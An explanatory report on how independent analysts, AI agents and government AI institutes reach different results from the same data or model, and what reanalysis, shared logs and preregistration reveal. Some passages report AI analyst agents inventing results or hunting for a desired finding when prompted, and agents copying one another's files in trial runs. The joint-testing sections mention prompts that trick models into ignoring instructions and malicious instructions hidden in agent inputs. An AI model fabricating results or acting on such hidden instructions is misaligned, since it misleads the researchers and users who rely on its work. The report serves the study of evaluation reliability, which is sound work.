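The immigration study by Breznau and colleagues is closer to a real dispute than these experiments, because its organisers asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses those answers to test whether the 71 teams' findings leaned towards their own views on immigration.

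Borjas and Breznau reported that pro-immigration teams estimated more favourable effects of immigration on public support for social policies than anti-immigration teams did. The gap was 0.085 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.031, which equals the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates. The gap was only 0.033 in the raw data, before they adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. They made this adjustment because a discipline may shape both a person's politics and their methods.

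The proposed mechanism was the choice of research design. Combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, and almost only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave strongly negative effects. Other participants, who rated the designs without knowing whose they were, gave lower marks to those from teams with strong views on either side than to those from moderate teams.

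Breznau and other colleagues had found no such effect in an earlier paper. Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier paper used the wrong comparison, because it held the teams' research designs constant. If a team's politics influence its design, and the design changes the estimate, comparing only teams with similar designs hides the influence of politics.

That argument is sound, but the result has not held up. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl, the Munich sociologists who had also reanalysed the football study, reproduced the published numbers. But they found that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also fell to roughly zero when they used the outcome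 measure and weights from the 2022 paper. In this report's terms, the finding passed reproduction but failed reanalysis. The dropped estimates were a mistake, while the choice of outcome measure and weights is closer to a judgement.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* goes further and suggests that the data could be read as showing no detectable bias, but there are too few data to show that there was none. A City Journal article by the original study's two authors says that fewer than one in ten participants wanted stricter immigration laws. With so few researchers on one side, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias, and the statistical significance of its result depended on just four teams.

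AI agents allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can instruct them to seek a particular result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four AI models on three datasets: the football data, an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, and a long-running US election survey. They fixed the quantity that each agent had to estimate, so a vague question can't explain much of the disagreement. They varied only the model and the framing. Some agents received a neutral description of the hypothesis, while others read that it was plausible or that it was implausible. Others received instructions to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, or to search aggressively until they found one.

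Agents given the aggressive instruction declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical framing, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Whether agents read that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. If people behave similarly, opponents should worry less about an analyst's opinions than about whether the analyst kept trying methods until one gave the desired result.

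Checking the analysts' work helped only partly. Bertran and colleagues had another AI model read the full log of every run and reject those with invented results or unsuitable methods. It rejected 57% of the runs with the aggressive instruction and 23% of the neutral ones, but the instruction still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have favoured analyses like its own.

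### One hundred and fifty AI agents

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the finance experiment with 150 AI agents. The agents used two Claude models from early 2026, both since superseded. Each worked alone on six questions about a decade of trading in a large US index fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study took roughly 27 years of working time.

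The agents often disagreed because of a single choice. The clearest case was trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Both can be true, because when a fund's price rises, people can trade fewer shares for more money. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates, and once Gao and Xiao separated the two groups, hardly any spread remained within either. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so the error bars did not reveal the problem.

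Volume was an extreme case. On the other five questions, the most influential choice explained 14% to 88% of the variance. A precise definition would have removed nearly all the disagreement about volume but much less of the disagreement about market efficiency, where no single choice explained more than 17%.

Other AI agents then reviewed each report, and the authors could revise their reports. The reviews led 42% of agents to change how they measured something, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. So none of the three experiments with peer review gives clear evidence that review alone narrows the interquartile range.

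In the last round, every agent read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that ended up with the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation, a common measure, switched to the measure used in those reports.

The changes in how agents measured volume suggest that many were copying. After reading the same five reports, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for either measure, most of the switches would have been in one direction. Because agents were swapping measures, the overall spread did not fall on every question. Gao and Xiao had already seen copying in trial runs, where agents found and used one another's files when they could reach them, so they ran the real experiment in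 sealed environments.

### Agreement as evidence

Analysts can come to agree because someone has specified the question or the method better, or because they have copied one another. The results may look the same either way, but only better specification gives a sceptic a reason to believe the answer. Analysts who copy a result add no new check on it, however many of them there are.

A standard formula puts a number on this. If *n* analysts have errors of similar size, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then averaging their answers is as good as averaging the answers of

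*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent analysts. With no correlation, 150 analysts count as 150. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two. The correlation need not come from copying in the literal sense. Analysts who learned from the same textbook, or agents that run on the same model, can make the same error without ever seeing one another's work.

By this standard, the narrowing in the DACA study is better evidence than that in the last round of the AI experiment. The economists got closer because they were analysing the same people with the same definitions, not because they had seen model answers. An error in the cleaned data could still have affected all their results, though. The later rounds of the human finance experiment fall somewhere in between. Opponents can protect themselves by recording their own analysis before they see the other side's, and by asking anyone who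 changes method to give a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

### Ten papers and four roles

Gao and Xiao concluded that it was wasteful to run 150 agents that kept rediscovering the same few choices. They designed a procedure that asks for the choices directly, in which no agent checks its own work. It starts by reproducing the published estimate from the original data, and goes no further if that fails. Four agents then take the main roles:

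- One agent **lists** every choice that an analyst might have made differently. For a typical paper it found between 138 and 266 options.
- Another **validates** the options against fixed criteria: an option must address the same question, suit the data statistically and not duplicate another. This agent also picks the significance test before anyone has seen a result.
- A third **implements** the analysis by writing a script that runs the combinations of valid options, usually 100 to 250 of them.
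- A fourth **reviews** the script, and nobody reads the results until the serious errors are fixed.

Across ten papers, reviewers recorded five errors that made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major errors. In one case, an agent had built a check that was supposed to show no effect, but the real effect had leaked into it, and the numbers would still have looked plausible.

The ten papers came from the archive of a leading management journal, and the median assessment cost $56. Gao and Xiao do not name the papers. For each one, they report the share of valid combinations that kept the published direction. They also report the share that both kept the direction and were statistically significant, which they call survival.

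| Paper | Kept the published direction | Survived (direction and significance) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome / second outcome | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis / secondary analysis | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

The highest survival rate in the paper's results is 78%, although its introduction describes survival as ranging from "unanimous" to zero. Only the direction of an effect was unanimous, in Paper A and in the main analysis of Paper F.

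The direction of results held up much better than their statistical significance, as it had when human analysts re-examined a random sample of 100 studies. Paper C studied a policy that applied to whole areas, but calculated its error bars as if smaller units within an area were independent. That is like giving one class a new textbook and counting each of its 30 pupils as a separate experiment. Calculating the error bars by area changed the paper's own result from highly significant (p below 0.001) to not significant (p = 0.15), though its direction held in 95% of combinations.

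A paper's survival rate does not prove it right or wrong. A low rate may just mean there were too few data to give a clear answer. Paper J had a high survival rate, with 91 surviving combinations, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

In five of the ten papers, the authors stated that some choice made no important difference, or that a diagnostic check raised no concern, but their own data contradicted them. A critic would hope to find such contradictions. The ten papers came from one journal and some were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the problem is.

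### What cheap reanalysis offers an opponent

An opponent with $56 and a few hours can now get a list of an evaluator's unstated choices and how much each one affects the result. Gao and Xiao tested their procedure on management research, but it would suit an AI test whose evaluator had published the model's answers. Agents could list the possible judges, the ways to treat refusals and the rules for combining attempts, then score the answers under every combination. The evaluator could also do this first and publish the results, which would give a sceptic information that few ordinary robustness sections offer. In Paper A, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but the typical effect was about half the published size.

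Cheap analysis also makes it easy to manufacture an objection. Suppose one honest analysis in five contradicts a published result. An opponent who commissions ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can publish only that one. The ten would cost about $32, based on the $3.17 median cost of an agent's first analysis in the finance experiment. Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI analysis should disclose the prompts and report the full range of results. An outsider could then rerun the prompts and see whether the published analysis was typical.

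Running more agents doesn't help if they all tend to make the same choices. When Gao and Xiao gave the finance questions to 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares. The Claude agents split 60 to 90 on that choice, so someone who had used only the OpenAI agents would have thought the question nearly settled. The two Claude models also differed from each other, with 87% of Sonnet agents measuring market efficiency by autocorrelation and no Opus agents doing so.

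All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, which the instructions may have encouraged. None averaged percentage changes, whereas 58% of the human teams did. The agents were arguably better off, because percentage changes gave absurd results with daily data. But if the method they all left out had been a good one, adding more agents of the same kind would not have revealed it.

The choice of model mattered for the ten papers too. An OpenAI model that repeated the whole procedure reached the same overall verdict on six of them. On Paper H, it used a different significance test, and survival rose from 0% to 38%. On Paper I, it never proposed a correction for existing trends, and survival rose from 10% to 46%. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an analysis choice made the published result look sturdier. A company defending its own score would therefore have a reason to prefer a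 model that proposes fewer of these choices.

Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the lists of choices from several models. Two opponents could each pick a model, merge the lists, add whatever their experts thought was missing, and agree on which options were valid before running anything. They would need to be especially careful with the significance test, where the models disagreed most. A dispute between AI companies is more complicated because the agent doing the reanalysis may be one side's product.

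Reanalysis can't show what a model would have done with a different scaffold. Someone has to run the model again to find out.

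## Three government institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. This is the closest AI testing has come to a many-analyst study in which every team runs the model itself. The model is now long out of date, but the reasons the three sets of scores differed still apply.

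*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise, which was a rehearsal for joint testing. The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, about a year later, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them anyway because they wanted to learn about the process of testing together. Their experts met every week and recorded their choices of prompts, randomness settings and length limits.

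Two of the three benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, allow a comparison between teams. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages.

| Institute | GSM8K, first score (%) | GSM8K, after debugging (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
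| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

### A mistake that the institutes could fix

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read through the transcripts together.

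The institutes traced the differences in their scores to token limits and to the way each team's software picked out the final answer from the model's text. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so a low token limit can cut it off before it answers. Software that accepts only one answer format can mark a correct answer as wrong. Once the institutes had fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

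Marking an answer wrong because the software failed to find it was a mistake rather than a judgement call. Singapore might not have noticed the mistake on its own, because 89.9% is a believable score.

The institutes reported a change only to the score that stood out. Teams that stop looking for bugs once their scores match will miss any bug they share. After the fix, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score. The UK had used different worked examples, which may explain the remaining gap, though some of it could be due to chance.

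### A judgement that they could only disclose

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples. The US gave no examples, but it wrote more prescriptive instructions, had the model reason before answering, and spent extra time improving the prompt for this benchmark. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's.

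The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's. If the model answers with four words and two of them appear in a three-word reference answer, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57.

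Which of the three scores was right depends on the purpose of the test. Sharing code could not settle the question, because each team's software had worked as intended. The institutes had chosen SQuAD 2.0 to see how often the model makes up an answer when the passage doesn't contain one. The UK's 73.3% is a better guide to what people will get if they write simple prompts, and the US's 82.7% is better evidence of what the model can do. But the US score could be too high if the team refined its prompt on the same questions it used for the final result, because the prompt might suit those questions better than new ones.

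The average of the three scores is 77.8, and they differ from it by −4.5, −0.3 and +4.9 points. Squaring these differences, adding them, dividing by two (one less than the number of teams) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The stated errors are 0.3 and 0.4 points, less than a tenth of that. Adding the two sources of variance barely changes the total:

√(4.7² + 0.4²) = 4.7

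Someone who had seen only the UK's result, 73.3 ± 0.4, would have had no reason to expect that another competent team could get 82.7.

The institutes did not define their plus-or-minus figures. The figures match one standard error if the teams used the usual question sets (1,319 questions for GSM8K and 11,873 for SQuAD 2.0). For example, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) is 0.6 points, the UK's figure for GSM8K. If they are standard errors, 95% error bars would be about twice as wide, but still far too narrow to cover the differences between teams on SQuAD 2.0.

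Three teams are also too few to measure the between-analyst spread well. Even if they had been a random sample of the teams that might have run the test, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 2.5 points or several times higher than 4.7. But the teams deliberately tried different prompts, so the 4.7 points show how far reasonable prompts can move a score, rather than how much teams would differ if each did what it thought best.

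The institutes published each score with a short description of its prompt, much as ARC Prize labelled Astra's two scores. They also found it useful to report the range of results across prompts.

### When AI judges and human graders disagree

The network organised two more joint exercises, one covering several languages and one on AI agents. The participants divided most of the work. Singapore ran the main safety tests, and the other countries translated the questions and graded the answers. The exercises therefore provide little evidence of how much independent teams' results would differ. The United States was not listed as a participant in either exercise.

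Most of these tests measured how safely models behave, not what they can do. But they also compared AI judges with human graders, which matters for capability evaluations too.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts included requests for help with crimes and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An AI judge and human graders both decided whether each response was acceptable. The judge and the graders disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%.

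A low rate of disagreement can hide a poor judge, as the Japanese institute's results for one set of 400 prompts show.

| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses that the AI judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses that the AI judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement on all responses | 10% | 5% |

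The judge missed 63% of the second model's unacceptable responses, compared with 49% of the first model's. It still looks better on the second model, where it disagreed with humans on only 5% of responses, because most responses were acceptable and the judge accepted nearly everything. All its errors favoured the models. Opponents who want to check a judge should look separately at how many bad answers it accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

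Disagreement most often arose when a response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as enough. Irrelevant details could also change its verdict. For example, the models wrote a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, in which the hero had a Western name, but rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons.

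The human graders were not a perfect standard either. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer graded the same response differently the second time. Some languages had only one grader. The Japanese team pointed out that graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

Some disagreements came from differences in law. One prompt asked for copyrighted text, and the Canadian team noted that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's work had already expired in Canada. The same response could count as helping someone break the law in one country and be harmless in another. Governments that test a model together need to agree on whose law applies before they grade responses.

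In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI agents. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, and two others acted as judges. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *International joint testing exercise* that one judge disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%. Across languages, the rate ranged from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second.

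Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a series of actions. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. In one case, a judge recognised that the agent had begun the task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

The higher rates may partly reflect better human grading. After feedback from the earlier exercise, the organisers moved the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet, so the verdicts probably influenced the human graders less. The models and tasks also changed, so the two exercises can't show how much each change mattered.

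The choice of grader could reverse a ranking. The Japanese team compared human grades with one judge's grades on 25 innocent English tasks in which a careless agent could leak private information. Human graders passed one model on 68% of the tasks and the other on 28%, while the judge passed them on 68% and 72%, respectively. On another 25 tasks, which had malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read, humans passed one model on 84% of the tasks and the judge passed it on 28%.

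Human graders in different countries also reached different totals. On the innocent English tasks, the Australian team reported a pass rate of 12% and the Japanese team reported 28% for what appears to be the same model. With only 25 tasks, that is three passes versus seven, a difference that a few borderline cases could explain.

### Shared set-ups and shared bugs

One part of the agent exercise did measure capability. The UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open models on two benchmarks of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a set-up with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

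Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither new prompts nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect. The tool result is weak evidence, because the models could often reach the missing tool through another one. The models were also fairly weak. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hold back more capable ones, and other settings that made little difference here may also matter for later models.

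As with the economists' cleaned data, a fault in a common set-up affects everyone who uses it. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and four of one model's ten attempts failed because of this. In another puzzle, the model had to download a file that its test environment couldn't reach. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those puzzles could still be solved another way, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures.

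The teams had each written their own code for GSM8K, so comparing their scores exposed Singapore's mistake. Because the institutes shared the puzzle files, they had to read the logs to find the faults in that test.

The published results also contain a contradiction. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature made Model E perform worse and had little effect on Model F. Their summary swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the summary's version on its website. The detailed analysis appears to be correct, because Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Outsiders can spot the error only because the institutes published the analysis as well as the summary.

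### What the network asks evaluators to write down

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Besides the logs and settings that evaluators should keep, it covers decisions they should make and explain:

- **Purpose.** Evaluators should say why they are running the test, define the ability they want to measure, list what they have left out, and explain why the benchmark measures that ability.
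- **Elicitation.** They should record every prompt and setting they tried, what they discarded and why. They should also report whether the model's safeguards were on.
- **Scoring.** They should explain how they combined repeated attempts, and report the uncertainty in the result.
- **AI judges.** They should compare a judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and consider using several judges.

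The network says evaluators who compare models should always score them by the same rules, but may give each model a different prompt if they want to find its best performance. By this standard, all three SQuAD 2.0 scores are legitimate, as long as each team says what it was trying to measure.

The document also addresses the risk that evaluators tune a prompt on the same questions they use for the reported score. It recommends setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score, though these percentages are only a rule of thumb. A score based on a quarter of the questions has twice the standard error, so the UK's 0.6 points on GSM8K would become 1.2. The larger error is worth accepting because differences between prompts can move a score by nine points.

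To catch faulty hosting, the network also recommends that evaluators check whether early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigate large differences. This could have alerted Singapore to its mistake. But it is riskier when the parties distrust each other, because an evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score disagrees with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. A sceptic would want the evaluator to check the logs just as carefully when the scores match.

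The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators would write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work on the model. The three institutes had already suggested preregistration after testing Llama, along with an agreement on how to report negative results. Preregistration would have made clear in advance that the SQuAD 2.0 scores would measure different things, though it would not have prevented a parsing bug.

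The document leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, all of which opponents are likely to dispute. It also does not cover how to interpret results, which is what people mainly disagreed about when OpenAI cited GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Questions that members left open

In February 2026, UK AISI listed questions the network's members had not agreed on. They included whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, how closely evaluators should have to follow a standard report template, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

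Some members have since published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Canada's institute argues for sharing as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model or let test questions get into training data. It would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as methods for breaking safeguards. An opponent in a dispute over whether a model is dangerous would most want to see these details.

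When money and time are short, France's institute recommends first identifying the decision that the test will inform, then running a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. The network's document leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice. The answer matters to critics who can't afford to repeat a company's full test, because the company could dismiss a smaller one as inadequate. The network plans to work next on guidance for testing agents.

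### Partners, not opponents

The institutes that tested Llama had little reason to hide anything from one another. Their governments were on good terms, none of the institutes had built the model, and they had deliberately chosen easy benchmarks. Singapore could correct its score without losing money or conceding a public argument. The exercise shows that sharing code and logs can resolve a disagreement, but not that opponents would agree to share them.

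The network is also not neutral between governments. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK and US institutes later jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but their governments are allies.

A company that had published a rival's GSM8K score as 89.9% would have had more to lose by handing over its logs. If it refused, the rival could rerun the test and report 96%, but could not prove that a token limit or a parsing bug had caused the difference.

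## What happened when critics re-ran published AI tests

The institutes that tested Llama could ask one another for code and logs, but critics of a published AI test usually have only the paper, and they argue with its authors in public. One of the best-known such disputes began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported that leading "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer, failed completely on puzzles above a certain size.

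### The puzzles and the collapse

For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a test they could make harder step by step, with answers that models were unlikely to have memorised. They chose four puzzles, two of which caused most of the argument. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

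The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also started to write less working, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Results also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

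Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way, though they acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Some readers went much further. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes the founder of an AI writing tool as saying that Apple had proved the models don't reason at all.

Newer models have long since replaced every model in this dispute, so neither side's results show what AI can do today.

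### A rebuttal written partly as a joke

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the text. RCR Wireless first attributed the reply to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back*, then published a correction. Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as satire. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying a researcher had told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality.

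Whether or not the rebuttal was meant as a joke, one of its objections was correct. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had included these unsolvable cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. Solving the puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens per move.

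| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A full list of moves exceeds the 64,000-token limit at 13 or more discs, so failures there can't be used to judge reasoning. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit.

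The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain this too. It assumed that a model rewrites the whole list after every move, so seven discs would take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 127) = 81,280 tokens, and six would be the most a model could manage. Readers pointed out that the models didn't work like this. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but kept the conclusion. In the corrected version, he argues that models stopped early by choice, and quotes one that broke off to avoid making its answer too long.

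To test reasoning separately from the ability to write out every move, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

### The defences of Apple

Gary Marcus defended Apple in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissing the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke". This was fair criticism of the token calculation, but some of the puzzles were still impossible to solve. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to a longer defence, but regarded Apple's paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to expose the models' failings.

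Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a later version of their paper, dropping the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 discs and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. They explain that six pairs need a larger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but they do not plainly admit that the original cases had no solution. They maintain that their finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

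The models' mistakes are good evidence against the claim that they stopped early by choice. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would instead have left an unfinished list of legal moves.

Other critics argued that a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, however large the puzzle. It would solve the puzzle with five discs 73% of the time (0.99³¹), with eight discs 8% of the time and with ten discs almost never. A graph of those results would look like a collapse, although the model's accuracy on each move would be the same for every puzzle size.

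Shojaee and colleagues responded by running one model, DeepSeek-R1, at temperature zero, where it still collapsed and did slightly worse than before. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because temperature zero removes most of the randomness from a model's answers but not its mistakes. Their other results are more persuasive. A model that makes a mistake about once in 40 moves would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. The error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle.

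The two sides also disagreed about whether models should be allowed to write programs. Shojaee and colleagues compared the test to a maths exam that students must work by hand because the teacher wants to see whether they understand the method. They added that models had probably seen standard programs for these puzzles in training. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots come with them. Re-running the test cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what the test should measure.

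### The Spanish replication

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles, using Apple's prompts with small changes. The team, from a Madrid robotics centre run by the Spanish National Research Council and a local university (CSIC-UPM), tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that wasn't in Apple's experiments, and ran it ten times on each puzzle.

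For the Tower of Hanoi, the team asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently at around eight discs. This is the most direct test of Lawsen's argument about answer length, and the result went against him. The team also had two copies of the model take turns. They struggled from four discs upwards, often making legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

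Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran Apple's River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. The team concluded that Apple's poor results had come from testing unsolvable puzzles.

That goes too far. Puzzles with more than five pairs can be solved only with a boat for at least four people, and a boat that size makes the task easy. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same two steps. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which is much harder. Unsolvable puzzles also can't explain why the models Apple tested failed with three pairs. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple used for three pairs, but it may have been a better model.

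The team also had trouble comparing its results with Apple's. Shojaee and colleagues had published their success rates in graphs but not in a table, so the Spanish researchers had to estimate the exact figures.

The replication confirmed that a strong model of the time failed at around eight discs and wrote less on puzzles that were too hard for it. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues rejected both camps' general conclusions. They argued that the models' ability depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and that what counts as reasoning may be a philosophical question.

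### Two scores for the same model

The argument about tools resembles the one over ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified the results, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

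As with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the two numbers have different uses. A customer or government that wants to know the most the model can do needs the 100% figure, while someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the 70.3%.

The scores also differ in how well they track progress. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with the adapted set-up and 62.7% with the standard one. The standard score then rose by 7.6 points, while the adapted score showed almost no improvement because it was already so close to 100%.

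OpenAI has an obvious reason to quote the first number and a competitor has one to quote the second, and neither would be lying. Apple could also have published two labelled results for each puzzle size, one for written lists of moves and one for programs. People would still have argued about which mattered more, but they would have learned from Apple that the results differed, rather than from a satirical paper.

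### Wrong answer keys

Like River Crossing, the multiple-choice test MMLU has marked models down for its own mistakes. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in MMLU. They gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out those where all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the key. There were 69, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

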